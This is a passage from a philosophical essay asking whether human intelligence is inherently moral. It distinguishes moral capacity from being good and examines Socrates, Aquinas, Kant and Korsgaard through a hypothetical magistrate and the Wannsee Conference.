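# Whether Human Intelligence Is Inherently Moral, and How a Moral Capacity Differs from Being Good

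## What the claim says and what it could mean

Philosophers and theologians have long asked whether intelligence and morality belong together, and biologists have asked too since the nineteenth century. A common answer is that any creature able to reason as humans do is moral by nature. Aristotle and other Greek and Roman philosophers held that people have moral values by nature, as the evolutionary biologist Ayala (2010) recounts in *The Difference of Being Human*. Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that any animal with strong social instincts would very probably acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as the human one. Catholic teaching reaches a similar view from the doctrine that God made human beings in his image. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) describes human intelligence as including an orientation towards truth and goodness.

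The difficulty is that intelligent people do terrible things, sometimes with the help of their intelligence. On 20 January 1942 fifteen senior officials of the Nazi state met in a villa on Lake Wannsee, in Berlin, to discuss the murder of Europe's Jews. *The Participants*, a volume of biographies of the fifteen by Jasch and Kreutzmüller, reports that ten of them had been to university and eight held doctorates. These degrees are weaker evidence of intelligence than they may seem. The book points out that a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is now, and thirteen of the men came from middle-class families, so their degrees are partly a sign of background. Still, their work required planning, legal skill and foresight. At follow-up meetings that year officials discussed forced sterilisation and the compulsory divorce of Jews from non-Jews, and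 the Propaganda Ministry had reservations about the divorces because its staff could predict how the Vatican would respond. The officials could foresee the consequences of their plans, but they worried about the wrong ones.

Whether the Wannsee Conference counts against the claim that human intelligence is inherently moral depends on what the claim means, and much of the confusion comes from the word "moral".

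### Two senses of "moral"

In the textbook *Ethics*, Frankena (1973) distinguished two uses of the word "moral". Often it means "right" or "good", and its opposite is "immoral". In phrases like "moral problem", "moral argument" and "moral code", it means "having to do with morality", and its opposite is "nonmoral". The noun "morality" has the same two uses.

"Moral" can mean open to moral assessment, or it can mean good. A plan to kill millions of people is moral in the first sense but immoral in the second, while a landslide that buries a village is neither moral nor immoral. A person who calls human intelligence inherently moral may therefore mean only that intelligent beings can tell right from wrong and have to answer for what they do. This applies to the Wannsee officials too, and people condemn them because they believe the officials had that capacity and responsibility. The person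 may instead mean that intelligence makes its owner good, and the fifteen officials are evidence against that claim.

"Amoral" is also ambiguous, because speakers use it both for things that have nothing to do with morality and for people who do not care about it. A course page at Lander University illustrates the difference: sipping water is nonmoral, while someone who knowingly sips hemlock, indifferent to the wrongness of suicide, acts amorally. (The example assumes that suicide is wrong, which many would dispute.) The indifferent drinker may understand the moral objection perfectly well and not care.

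There is a further ambiguity, separate from Frankena's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes a descriptive sense of "morality" from a normative one. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality*, the word in its descriptive use refers to what people consider good or bad, and in its normative use to what actually is good or bad. One can speak of the morality of the SS in the descriptive sense without approving of it. Read descriptively, the claim that intelligence brings morality with it means that intelligent creatures will have some moral code, while read normatively, it suggests that they will tend to find the right one. Ayala notes that people in all cultures pass value judgments on conduct, which is good support for the descriptive reading but no support for the normative one.

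The normative sense of morality also includes a link to intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines morality in this sense as a code of conduct that anyone who meets certain "intellectual and volitional conditions" would accept, and a person who meets those conditions counts as a moral agent. The conditions almost always include rationality, so moral agency requires some degree of intelligence, which hardly anyone denies. Philosophers disagree about whether intelligence is sufficient. The volitional conditions leave open the possibility of a being that understands everything but lacks some feature of the will that a moral agent needs.

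### Intelligence, moral capacity and being good

Intelligence needs a definition that does not settle the matter in advance. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) acknowledges that psychologists have had trouble agreeing on one. The closest they have to a shared statement is probably *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*. According to Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann (2020), 52 intelligence researchers published this letter in the *Wall Street Journal* after the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book about IQ and American society. The signatories described intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. They added that it is more than book learning or skill at taking tests. Their list includes no moral abilities, and a person needs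 nearly everything on it to swindle others successfully.

Intelligence is the general ability to understand, foresee consequences, reason and solve problems. IQ is only a score on tests that psychologists designed to measure that ability. Some writers use "intelligence" more broadly; the Vatican document, for instance, counts following one's conscience as part of exercising it. That definition builds in part of the connection with morality, and it implies that the Wannsee officials used their intelligence badly, however well they planned. This usage is coherent, but a psychologist who says that intelligence has no moral content is using the word in a different sense and need not be contradicting it.

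Moral capacity is the ability to judge actions right or wrong and to let that judgment guide what one does. Ayala calls the tendency to make such judgments the capacity for ethics. He distinguishes it from the norms a person uses to judge, much as the ability to speak a language differs from speaking Spanish. A person can therefore have the full capacity and still judge by dreadful norms.

Moral orientation is a pull towards the good, which moral capacity alone does not include. Someone with the capacity but no orientation would be like a traveller who can read and follow a map but does not want to go anywhere on it.

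Exercise is the use of a capacity on a particular occasion, and a person can use a capacity well, badly or not at all. For example, a driver with excellent eyesight can watch the road, misread a sign, or never look up from the radio.

Being good requires the most, because a person must reliably judge and act well, and do so for the right reasons. One decent act is not enough. A spotless record is not enough either if the reasons are wrong, as when an official turns down every bribe only because auditors are in the building.

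Aristotle's account of virtue shows why capacity and goodness need separate names. Ayala counts him among the thinkers who held that people have moral values by nature, yet Aristotle writes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that none of the moral virtues arises in us by nature and that they come from habit. He argues that training cannot reverse what a thing does by nature. A stone naturally moves downwards, and it cannot be trained to rise even if someone throws it up ten thousand times. Human character does respond to training, so virtue cannot be natural in the way that falling is natural to the stone. The two statements are consistent if nature supplies a capacity that must be developed into virtue through practice.

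### The magistrate

A magistrate must decide whether to jail a man charged with burglary until his trial, which is some months off. The prosecutor wants him jailed because he may flee or offend again. The defendant's lawyer answers that he has a job and a small daughter and will turn up. No court has found him guilty of anything. The magistrate is intelligent, and she has the moral capacity, since she can tell fair from unfair treatment. She would see at once what was wrong with locking a man up because of his accent.

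Much can still go wrong. She may not use the ability at all, as when it is the fortieth case of the day and she signs the prosecutor's form without opening the file. She may read every page and remain unsure of the facts, since nobody can know whether this man will come back to court. Or she may feel confident about the facts but be unsure whether the safety of possible victims ever justifies jailing someone whom no court has convicted. Philosophers call doubt about which moral view is right "moral uncertainty", and more police work would not resolve it. She may also judge wrongly, for example by treating his poverty as evidence that he will run.

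She may also do all of it well, weighing strong evidence fairly and detaining him for good reasons, and months later a jury may hear proof that another man broke into the house. Someone who knew only that an innocent person had spent those months in jail could not tell whether the magistrate had been lazy, mistaken or blameless, and she has the same capacity in all three cases.

### Four claims of different strength

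People who say that intelligence is inherently moral may have any of four claims in mind.

- The judgment claim: any being with human-level intelligence can make moral judgments.
- The motivation claim: the moral judgments that such a being makes will move it, at least somewhat.
- The accuracy claim: greater intelligence makes moral judgments more likely to be correct.
- The conduct claim: greater intelligence makes people behave better.

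The judgment and motivation claims are about every being above a certain threshold of intelligence, so one clear exception would refute either of them. The accuracy and conduct claims say only that more intelligence tends to bring improvement, which can be true despite many exceptions. The Wannsee meeting therefore refutes the idea that intelligence or education guarantees decent conduct, but it doesn't refute the conduct claim. Fifteen holders of high office under one regime cannot show how intelligent people generally behave, or how the same men would have behaved if they had been less intelligent.

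None of the four claims implies the next one on the list without a further premise. A second magistrate, as clever as the first, might be able to explain whether any detention is unfair and why, yet sign an unfair order without a qualm when it is convenient. If such a person is possible, the judgment claim can be true and the motivation claim false. To get from one to the other, we have to add internalism, the view that judging an act wrong already involves some motivation not to do it. Internalists reply that this magistrate does not really judge anything to be unfair and only reports what other people call unfair. They may be right, but their reply rests on a theory of what moral judgment is, and her intelligence plays no part in it.

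Even if the motivation claim is also true, the accuracy claim needs two further premises, that moral questions have correct answers and that reasoning tends to bring people closer to them whatever their upbringing. Consider a third magistrate, who grew up in a country whose schools and courts taught that the liberty of people from a certain province matters very little. She is conscientious, and her moral judgments motivate her. She detains people from the province on slight suspicion and believes that she is doing her duty. If she were more intelligent, she might recognize that the doctrine is wrong, or she might apply it more consistently and find better answers to its critics. Darwin allowed for something like this when he wrote that other social animals with human intellects might have a sense of right and wrong and yet follow "widely different lines of conduct". Someone who uses "morality"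 only in the descriptive sense can state the accuracy claim only as a claim about knowing the local code.

Suppose that more intelligent magistrates do judge more accurately. One of them sees that the evidence against a defendant is too thin to hold him, which her colleagues would miss. She also sees that she will lose a promotion if she releases him, so she signs an order to hold him, worded so that no higher court will overturn it. Her judgment was better than her colleagues', but her conduct was, if anything, worse, since they would have made the same order by honest mistake. The motivation claim does not rule this out, because her ambition can still outweigh a judgment that moves her "at least somewhat". To get from better judgment to better conduct, the argument also needs the premise that people mostly act on their better judgments, and that intelligence does not increase the power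 to get away with wrongdoing faster than it increases moral insight.

The conduct claim could also be true while the accuracy claim is false. Intelligent magistrates might take fewer bribes only because they foresee more clearly that bribes are discovered. Their records would look better and defendants would be better off, but their motive would be fear of exposure rather than the honesty that motivates a good person.

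Writers on the subject fall roughly into five camps, according to which of the listed claims they accept. The first, which includes Thomas Aquinas and the Vatican, holds that intelligence aims at the good. It accepts the judgment claim and a form of the motivation claim, but not the conduct claim as it stands, because a free person can choose wrongly. The second follows Immanuel Kant in holding that reasoning about action commits a person to morality. It accepts the judgment claim, and accepts the motivation claim so far as the person is rational. Ayala represents the third, which regards moral judgment as a by-product of evolved intelligence and traces it to the abilities to foresee, to value and to choose. This view accepts the judgment claim and does not depend on the others. The fourth holds that intelligence serves any aim, and includes defenders of the orthogonality thesis (that almost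 any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal). It rejects the motivation and conduct claims, though it can grant the judgment claim and even the accuracy claim. The fifth follows Aristotle in holding that people can use a moral capacity well or badly. It accepts the judgment claim and at most a weak motivation claim, and credits sound judgment and good conduct to upbringing and habit more than to intelligence.

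## The view that intelligence is directed to the good

People in the first camp believe that anyone who thinks about what to do is already aiming at something good, and that people who do terrible things have gone wrong in pursuing it. Socrates gave the classic argument for this and concluded that nobody does wrong willingly, which most people since have found unbelievable. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, agreed that everyone aims at the good but held that people can do wrong knowingly. The Catholic Church's current teaching mostly follows him.

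### Socrates on being overcome by pleasure

In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates and Protagoras, a sophist (a paid teacher of wisdom and public life), agree that whoever has learned what is good and bad will act accordingly. Socrates says most people believe instead that a man can have knowledge and still follow passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear, which drag his knowledge about like a slave. The obvious objection to Socrates and Protagoras is that many people know what is best and do something else because, as they put it, pleasure overcame them.

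Socrates answers by asking why people call certain pleasures bad. He thinks they object only to the disease and poverty that can follow from food, drink or sex, not to the enjoyment. Likewise, they call harsh medical treatment and military service good, although both hurt, because these later bring benefits such as health and the safety of cities. It seems that these people measure good and bad by pleasure and pain alone, and call a pleasure bad only when it takes away more pleasure than it gives or brings greater pain. Socrates invites them to name some other standard, and Protagoras agrees that they could not.

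If "good" and "pleasant" are two names for one thing, Socrates can swap them. "He did what he knew was bad because pleasure overcame him" becomes "he did what he knew was bad because good overcame him", which sounds ridiculous. The good must have been smaller than the bad that came with it, or the man would have made no mistake. So being "overcome" must mean accepting something bad in exchange for a smaller good.

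Plato's Socrates argues that people choose what is worse for them because pleasures and pains look bigger when they are near. Suppose a man can expect three units of pleasure from another bottle tonight and ten units of pain tomorrow (the numbers are illustrative, not Plato's). Tonight the pleasure looks like twelve units and the pain like four, so he misjudges the amounts and drinks. An art of measurement that corrected for nearness would have saved him, and Socrates counts the lack of this art as ignorance. He holds that "no one willingly goes after evil or what he thinks to be evil".

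Socrates extends the result to courage. He says that going to war is honourable, and he and Protagoras have already agreed that what is honourable is good and pleasant. A coward who refuses to fight is therefore turning down the better and pleasanter course, and Socrates concludes that he does so because he doesn't know what is really dreadful. Protagoras nods very reluctantly at the claim that cowardice is ignorance, and he stops nodding when Socrates infers that courage is wisdom.

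Protagoras had reason to hesitate earlier, when he said it was safer to hold that some pleasant things are not good. The argument depends on hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good, and without it the swap fails. A man who breaks a promise to a friend in order to go drinking may know that loyalty is better than drink. It is not absurd to say that pleasure overcame him, because loyalty and pleasure are not larger and smaller amounts of the same thing.

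Even if hedonism is true, the swap shows only that accepting ten units of pain for three of pleasure is a bad choice, and people do make bad choices. To show that nobody makes one knowingly, Socrates needs the further premise that people always choose what they take to be the greater good. He asks whether it could be otherwise, and Protagoras says it couldn't. But most people had in mind exactly the drinker who says "I'll regret this" as he pours, and Aristotle later treated him as a real case of weakness of will.

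### Nobody wants to be miserable

Plato's *Meno*, also in Lamb's 1924 translation, contains a shorter argument that doesn't rely on hedonism. Meno says that virtue is desiring honourable things and being able to get them, and that some people desire bad things instead. Socrates divides these people into two groups. Some think the bad thing will benefit them, so they do not know it is bad, and they really desire the good they suppose it to be. Others supposedly know that it will harm them, but then they must also know that harm makes people miserable, and nobody wishes to be miserable. Socrates concludes that nobody desires what is bad.

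Socrates points out that if everyone desires the good, then as far as this desire goes "one man is no better than another". On this account, moral orientation is part of human nature and can't be what makes some people good and others bad. Socrates infers that the difference must lie in the ability to get good things, and Meno agrees, counting gold and high office among them. Socrates then gets him to admit that acquiring gold unjustly is a vice. A person can therefore want the good and be very capable of getting what he wants without being virtuous.

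The argument works best when "bad" means bad for the person who does the desiring. A thief knows that theft is bad for the victim, and he can want to steal without wanting to be miserable. To conclude that nobody willingly does wrong, Socrates also needs the premise that wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer. He believes this and defends it at length in another dialogue, the *Gorgias*. Barney cites the same dialogue in *Plato on the Desire for the Good* for Socrates' claim that what people want when they act is some beneficial outcome. Someone who doubts that injustice harms the unjust can accept everything Socrates says to Meno and still believe that swindlers knowingly do wrong.

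Socrates claims that knowledge of good and bad guarantees good conduct. This is much stronger than the conduct claim, but it concerns knowledge of what is worth having and what is worth fearing, and a person with a great talent for planning and abstract thought may have very little of that knowledge. The Wannsee officials could have been both highly intelligent and, in Socrates's sense, ignorant. More intelligence would improve conduct only if it helped people acquire this knowledge, and neither argument shows that it does.

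### Aquinas on what everyone knows

In *The Natural Law*, in the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas compares reasoning about what to do with reasoning about what is true. All reasoning about truth depends on the principle that one must not affirm and deny the same thing at once, and nobody can prove this principle from anything more basic. Practical reasoning has a starting point of the same kind. Anyone who acts does so for some end, which has the character of something good. The first precept is therefore that people ought to do and pursue good and avoid evil, and all the other precepts of natural law rest on it.

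This leaves open which things are good, and Aquinas identifies them from what human beings are naturally inclined towards. Like everything else that exists, they tend to preserve themselves. Like other animals, they mate and raise their young. As rational beings, they are inclined to know the truth about God and to live in society. From these last inclinations he derives precepts such as avoiding ignorance and not offending the people one has to live with.

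Grisez (1965), in *The First Principle of Practical Reason*, rejects a reading of the first precept shared by many of Aquinas's supporters and critics. They read it as a command, "Do good and avoid evil", which people find in their conscience as though God had written it there. Grisez takes the precept to cover all practical reasoning, including reasoning about how to do wrong. A burglar who plans his route is pursuing something he regards as good (money) and avoiding something he regards as bad (arrest). If Grisez is right, the precept explains why human action has a purpose but doesn't determine whether that purpose is morally good.

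Aquinas calls the standing grasp of such first principles "synderesis". In the 1920 English translation on New Advent, he argues that practical reasoning, like theoretical reasoning, has to begin from something people know without investigation. He denies that synderesis is a power, because a rational power can produce opposite results, as reasoning can lead to truth or error, while synderesis inclines people only to good. He calls it a natural habit, meaning a disposition people have even when they aren't using it. He also says that no one is mistaken about the principles themselves.

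Celano (2013), in *The Foundation of Moral Reasoning*, traces the idea of synderesis back to Jerome's commentary on Ezekiel, which describes a spark of conscience that nothing can extinguish. Celano explains that Aquinas and other medieval writers wanted a more secure foundation for morality than Aristotle's, which rested on the choices of the good person. Synderesis let them claim that everyone has this foundation, whether or not they are good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Conscience*, medieval thinkers saw synderesis and conscience as the link between human psychology and the basis of morality.

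For Aquinas, conscience is the act of applying this knowledge to a particular case. He argues that it is an act because people can lay it aside, which they could not do with a power. The magistrate who signs the prosecutor's form without opening the file still has synderesis, since she knows that she should not wrong people. But she doesn't exercise her conscience, because she doesn't ask what that knowledge requires for this defendant. If she admits to herself that night that she never read the file and judges that she did wrong, she is using her conscience then. In Aquinas's terms, her conscience witnesses when she admits what she failed to do, and accuses or torments her when she judges that it was wrong.

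### How people with this knowledge go wrong

Aquinas thinks everyone knows the most general principles equally well, but that people agree less as they reason about more particular cases. The principle that one should act reasonably implies that one should return what others have entrusted to one. This is usually right, but it would be wrong to return something to an owner who means to use it to harm one's country. In other cases, a rule holds but people fail to see it. Aquinas cites Julius Caesar's report that the Germans once saw nothing wrong with banditry, and attributes such failures to passion, bad habits or a bad natural condition.

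Aquinas then asks whether anything can remove the natural law from the human heart. He answers that nothing can remove its general principles, although desire or another passion can stop a person from applying them to a given act. Corrupt customs or bad arguments can remove the more specific precepts altogether. The conscientious magistrate whose schools taught her to discount the liberty of people from one province has lost a specific precept through custom. The possibility of losing precepts through bad arguments matters for the accuracy claim, because intelligence may help a person see through an argument for cruelty, but it also helps people invent such arguments. Aquinas gives no reason to expect that it will help more with the first than with the second.

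His account of choice leaves even more room for wrongdoing. In *The Objects of the Will* he describes the will as a rational appetite. All appetites are for something good, he argues, but a rational appetite follows what a person apprehends, which can be mistaken. The will can therefore tend towards something that isn't good in reality, as long as the person sees it as good in some way. Philosophers call this "the guise of the good".

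A person may even know that an act is wrong and choose it for the sake of something else. In the older translation hosted by the online library CCEL, Aquinas compares such a person to a man who knowingly gives up a limb to save his life, because he loves his life more. Someone whose will is out of order loves riches or pleasure more than the order of reason, and knowingly accepts a moral loss to get them. The ambitious magistrate does this when she detains a man on thin evidence to protect her promotion. She has judged correctly that the promotion is worth something and that the detention order is unjust, but she cares more about the promotion than about justice.

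Aquinas and Socrates both think that a person who acts unjustly is pursuing a good, but they explain her fault differently. Socrates has to say that she doesn't really know which course is better. Aquinas can say that she knows perfectly well that she is acting unjustly, and that her fault is mainly in what she loves. On his view, everyone is drawn towards the good, but many people still act badly because this general pull doesn't settle which good a person will put first.

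### The Vatican's current statements

The Vatican takes much the same position in *Antiqua et Nova*, its January 2025 note on how artificial intelligence differs from human intelligence. It describes human intelligence as oriented towards truth and goodness (paragraph 29), and says that people have a capacity for intellectual understanding by nature, "whether exercised well or poorly" (paragraph 15). It counts conscience as part of exercising intelligence (paragraph 39) and describes it as calling a person to do good and avoid evil, which is close to Aquinas's first precept. The Vatican also says that human freedom allows people to choose what is wrong (paragraph 40).

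Other passages in the same note set a higher standard, describing "true intelligence" as shaped by divine love and intelligence "in its fullest sense" as including the ability to savour what is true, good and beautiful. A clever but cruel man is presumably intelligent only in the ordinary sense. A reader who confuses the two senses could conclude that intelligence makes people good, but that would be true only in the second sense, because its definition already includes much of what it is to be good.

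The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter of papal teaching, is about protecting the human person in an age of artificial intelligence. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his encyclical on the condition of workers.

### What depends on faith

An atheist can assess much of this. Socrates argues from what his listeners admit about their own choices. Aquinas's claims that people act for ends and that reasoning must start somewhere don't depend on scripture either. Other parts do depend on faith, such as the beliefs that God made human beings in his image and that the Holy Spirit pours love into their hearts. The Vatican makes this distinction itself at one point, saying that "for believers" the capacity of intelligence includes growing in knowledge of God's mysteries by reasoning about revealed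 truths.

Aquinas's claim that natural inclinations point to real goods is the hardest part of his view to classify. He argues for it philosophically. Everything tends to act in the way that suits its form, as fire tends to give warmth. The form of a human being is a rational soul, so human beings naturally tend to act according to reason, which he holds is to act virtuously. Few scientists would now explain fire this way, since chemistry accounts for the heat without supposing that giving warmth suits the fire. A believer can reply that God made human nature good, so its inclinations deserve some trust. Someone without that belief needs another reason to trust them, especially since people also seem naturally inclined to favour their relatives and be wary of strangers. Aquinas would say that reason should put the inclinations in order. That is sensible, but it means the standard for judging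 the inclinations has to come from reason rather than from the inclinations themselves.

### Wanting what is bad

Aquinas supports his claim that the natural law is permanent by quoting a line from the second book of Augustine's *Confessions*, which says that no wickedness erases the law in human hearts. Augustine uses the line to introduce a story that seems to conflict with the guise of the good. When he was sixteen, he and some friends stole a load of pears from a neighbour's tree at night. They weren't hungry, he had better pears at home, and they threw most of the fruit to the pigs. He later wrote that he enjoyed the theft itself, because it was forbidden.

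Michael Stocker, in *Desiring the Bad* (1979), argued that people often desire the bad and that philosophers had tied wanting much too closely to valuing. People who are furious, jealous or humiliated often want to harm someone for the sake of the harm itself. Stocker also described the opposite failure, in which a person sees that something is good but does not want it. His example is a politician who once cared a great deal about the suffering of others. He still believes that he could do some good, but after years of disappointment he no longer wants to. Despair, illness and tiredness can have the same effect.

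In *Thomas Aquinas on Moral Wrongdoing*, McCluskey begins with the philosopher Peter Kivy's idea of "unmotivated malice", malice that serves neither the agent's own interests nor anybody else's. Kivy took the idea from Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, in which a ship's master-at-arms destroys a young sailor who has done him no harm. McCluskey asks whether human beings can choose evil for its own sake, which a follower of Aquinas has to deny.

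Thomists usually reply by looking for the good that the agent saw. The angry man sees revenge as settling a score, and the master-at-arms may get relief from his envy. Augustine explains his own theft of pears in the same way, suggesting that he was enjoying a feeble imitation of God's freedom from rules and saying that he would never have stolen them alone. Freedom and the company of friends are both goods, so he wanted something good, although he went after it stupidly. Aquinas claims that whatever people will seems good to them, not that they will everything that seems good, and he notes that a person can will an end without willing the means. The tired politician is therefore a problem for a strong version of the motivation claim, but not a counterexample to the guise of the good.

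This reply may make the doctrine trivial. If defying a rule counts as a good whenever someone enjoys it, then no desire could count against the doctrine, and "good" seems to mean only "attractive to me". People do want what attracts them, but that is obvious and has nothing to do with morality.

David Velleman argued against this view in *The Guise of the Good* (1992) by comparing desire with belief. A person who believes that it is raining is trying to get the facts right, and gives up the belief on seeing dry streets. Someone who imagines rain also pictures it as real, but hasn't failed if the streets are dry. Velleman argues that to want something is to regard it as a thing to bring about, and that a person can do this without trying to get its value right. He considers Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil be thou my Good". Elizabeth Anscombe had suggested in *Intention* (1957)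 that even Satan could say what was good about this, namely the liberty of a will that submits to nobody. Velleman objects that a Satan who turns to evil only because he has found something good in it still loves the good, and so is hardly satanic.

The best Thomist answer, I think many readers will find, is that people can be wrong about an apparent good.

The ambitious magistrate may get her promotion and then realize it was never worth having. If "good" had meant only "attractive to me", she would have nothing to correct, because the promotion did attract her. Velleman could say that her later judgment is about the promotion's value and was never part of wanting it. The Thomist answer is more convincing when people think a decision over and ask whether a thing is worth having than it is for acts done in a mood, such as smashing a plate.

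Even if the answer succeeds, the good that people aim at need not be moral. On Grisez's reading, the first precept applies to the burglar too. The precept supports the idea that intelligent agents can give reasons for what they do and can discover that those reasons were poor, but this is only part of moral capacity. Aquinas relies on synderesis for something closer to the judgment and motivation claims. He describes it as inciting people to good and murmuring at evil. His argument that reasoning needs a starting point can't establish that everyone experiences this, because that is a question about human psychology.

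The specific precepts do have moral content, but they need more support than the guise of the good can give them. Aquinas derives the duty not to offend others from the inclination to live in society. The men at Wannsee also lived in society and cooperated smoothly with their colleagues, but they had decided that Jews were not part of the society that mattered. To condemn them on Aquinas's principles, one has to add that the duty covers everyone who shares a rational nature, whether or not a group accepts them. Aquinas would certainly have said that human beings share one nature, but someone can pursue apparent goods without granting that other people's good has any claim on him. Kant tried to derive that claim from reason itself, without relying on human inclinations.

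## The view that reasoning about action commits a person to morality

Immanuel Kant argued that anyone who reasons about what to do is committed to acting on principles that everyone could share. The commitment doesn't depend on sympathy or on God having made human nature good. A person can ignore it, just as she can contradict herself, but she can't escape it by saying that she doesn't care. If Kant is right, the judgment claim holds for every being that reasons about how to act, and the motivation claim holds to the extent that the being is rational.

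Kant did not think that such beings always behave well, and neither do his followers. Christine Korsgaard, probably the best-known living defender of his argument, believes that human beings are the only moral animals. Korsgaard (2021) explains in *Valuing Our Humanity* that she means only humans can do things that are morally good or bad. She uses "moral" as the opposite of "nonmoral", not of "immoral".

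### From a free will to the moral law

Kant's argument opens the third part of his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He first defines a will as a rational being's power to cause things. When the magistrate decides to release a defendant and signs the order, her decision causes his release. A will is free if it can cause things without anything outside it, such as a threat or a bribe, determining what it does. According to Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, Kant also counts a person's own desires as outside her will, because she still has to decide whether to act on them.

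The next premise is that causes work according to laws. If heat melted some pieces of wax and not others for no reason, nobody would call it the cause of the melting. A free will is a kind of cause, so it must follow a law too. Kant calls a lawless free will an absurdity. A person whose arm jerked about at random, for example, would not be acting freely.

Kant argues that a free will must give itself its own law, because a will that took its law from outside would not be free. He calls this autonomy. The law can't be one like "do whatever makes you rich", which depends on a desire for money. Once all laws that depend on desires are excluded, the only remaining requirement is that the will's principle be fit to be a law. Kant calls this requirement the categorical imperative: act only on a maxim (the principle behind an action) that you can also will as a universal law. He concludes that "a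 free will and a will under moral laws are one and the same".

Korsgaard uses Plato's example of a borrowed weapon to show what the test is supposed to detect. One man keeps his own weapon because he wants it. Another refuses to return a friend's weapon because he wants it for himself. A third refuses to return it because the friend has gone mad and may hurt someone. Only the second man's maxim is bad, because nobody would lend if everyone kept borrowed things whenever they liked them. He does the same thing as the third man and has the same purpose as the first, so the fault is in how the action and the purpose fit together.

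Kant argues that people have to think of themselves as free in this sense when they act, and that the laws of a free being therefore apply to them, though he does not claim to prove that anyone is free. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, supports him with a thought experiment. Suppose you know that a device in your brain is programming everything you do today by controlling your thoughts. You decide to work, then realize that the device made you decide that. You rebel and decide to go shopping, but the device must have programmed that too. Knowing about the device does not help you decide, and to do anything at all you have to choose as if you were free.

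Kant worried that he had argued in a circle, by assuming freedom to explain why the moral law binds us and then inferring from freedom that it does. His solution in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (Jonathan Bennett's modernized version, 2005) is that people see themselves from two standpoints. As part of nature, a person can explain her behaviour by her desires and their causes. As a thinker who reaches her own conclusions, she has to regard her reason as independent of those causes. Kant adds that even the worst villain, when he hears of honest and generous people, wishes he were like them. He gives no evidence for this psychological claim, which his method was supposed to make unnecessary.

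Three years later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant stopped trying to derive morality from freedom. Instead, he called our awareness of the moral law a "fact of reason" and derived freedom from it. This does little to answer a sceptic who says he is aware of no such law.

Korsgaard thinks that Kant had no need to retreat. He found nothing puzzling about the rule that people should take the means to their ends, because he thought desire supplied the motive for following it. She replies that a person is committed to exercise only once she makes health her goal, not when she merely wants to be healthy. Reason then requires her to exercise whether or not she feels like it. So anyone who accepts this rule already accepts that reason can require people to do things they don't feel like doing, and has no special ground for doubting the categorical imperative. This is a good reply to people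 who find prudence obvious but morality mysterious. But it doesn't show that reason requires anyone to consider other people's interests, and Korsgaard herself says that Kant still had to prove the connection between autonomy and morality.

### Korsgaard's argument from reflection

The gap between giving oneself a law and being committed to the moral law is easy to overlook because every law is universal in some sense. Korsgaard points out that someone could adopt the law of acting on whatever desire she has at the moment, or an egoist's law of promoting her own interests over her whole life. Either would satisfy the requirement in Kant's argument that she give herself a law. The argument reaches the moral law only if the law must be one that all rational beings could agree to live by together. Korsgaard's own six-step argument is meant to close this gap.

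1. Human beings can step back from their impulses. Other animals, she believes, simply act on what they perceive and want, but a person can notice a desire and ask whether to act on it.
2. Once she has asked, the desire can't settle the question by itself. She needs a reason, which means that she must be able to endorse acting on the desire when she thinks about it.
3. What she can endorse depends on how she identifies herself. Korsgaard calls this her "practical identity", a description under which she values herself, such as being a doctor, a Catholic or somebody's friend.
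4. These identities bind her only because she is a being who needs some identity of this kind in order to act. She may stop being a Catholic, but she can't stop needing reasons.
5. So if she has reasons to do anything, she must value her own humanity, meaning her nature as a being of this kind.
6. So she must value everyone else's humanity too.

The first two steps are the most secure. Even a man who says that he just does whatever he feels like has an answer to the question of what to do, and it works as a principle. The third step fits much of how people talk. They say that a psychiatrist doesn't betray her patients' confidences, without needing to add that she ought not to, and they say "I couldn't live with myself if I did that."

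To illustrate the fourth and fifth steps, suppose the magistrate asks why she should care about being a good judge. She may answer that her family would be ashamed of a bad one, but then she can ask why she should care about being a good daughter. Korsgaard thinks the questions end when the magistrate sees that she is a human being, and that human beings have to live by some conception of themselves, such as judge or daughter. She could still ask whether it matters what human beings do, but if she answers no, she has no reason to do anything, including continuing the inquiry.

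Many readers have objected that a condition of all value need not itself be valuable, just as sunlight makes life on earth possible without being alive. Korsgaard now answers that valuing a person consists in treating what matters to that person as worth pursuing. Someone who pursues a thing only because it matters to her is therefore already valuing herself. This answer gives the fifth step a better basis, but it makes "valuing oneself" mean much less than self-respect, since a man who despises himself but still gets up to make breakfast counts as valuing himself.

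### From one's own humanity to everyone's

The sixth step is the weakest. The usual argument for it is that if my humanity makes my desires into reasons, consistency requires that yours do the same for your desires. Korsgaard concedes the standard objection, which is that consistency requires only that I recognize your desires as reasons for you. I can admit that you have as much reason to want the last seat in the lifeboat as I do and still try to get there first.

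Korsgaard instead denies that reasons are private. She borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that there couldn't be a language whose words referred to something that only one person could ever understand. Using a word with a meaning requires following a rule, and nobody can follow a rule that she can't get wrong. Korsgaard thinks reasons work the same way. A reason concerns what a person should do, and she can fail to do it, so people must be able to share reasons.

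She also relies on what happens when people talk. If someone calls your name, you can keep walking, but you'll now be ignoring them, and you'll probably feel you owe them an excuse. When a student asks to see a teacher who has to go home, they look for a time that suits them both, and each treats the other's commitments as relevant to the decision. And if you are tormenting a stranger who says "How would you like it if someone did that to you?", you realize you would resent it and think the other person ought to stop, so you can't hear the plea as mere noise.

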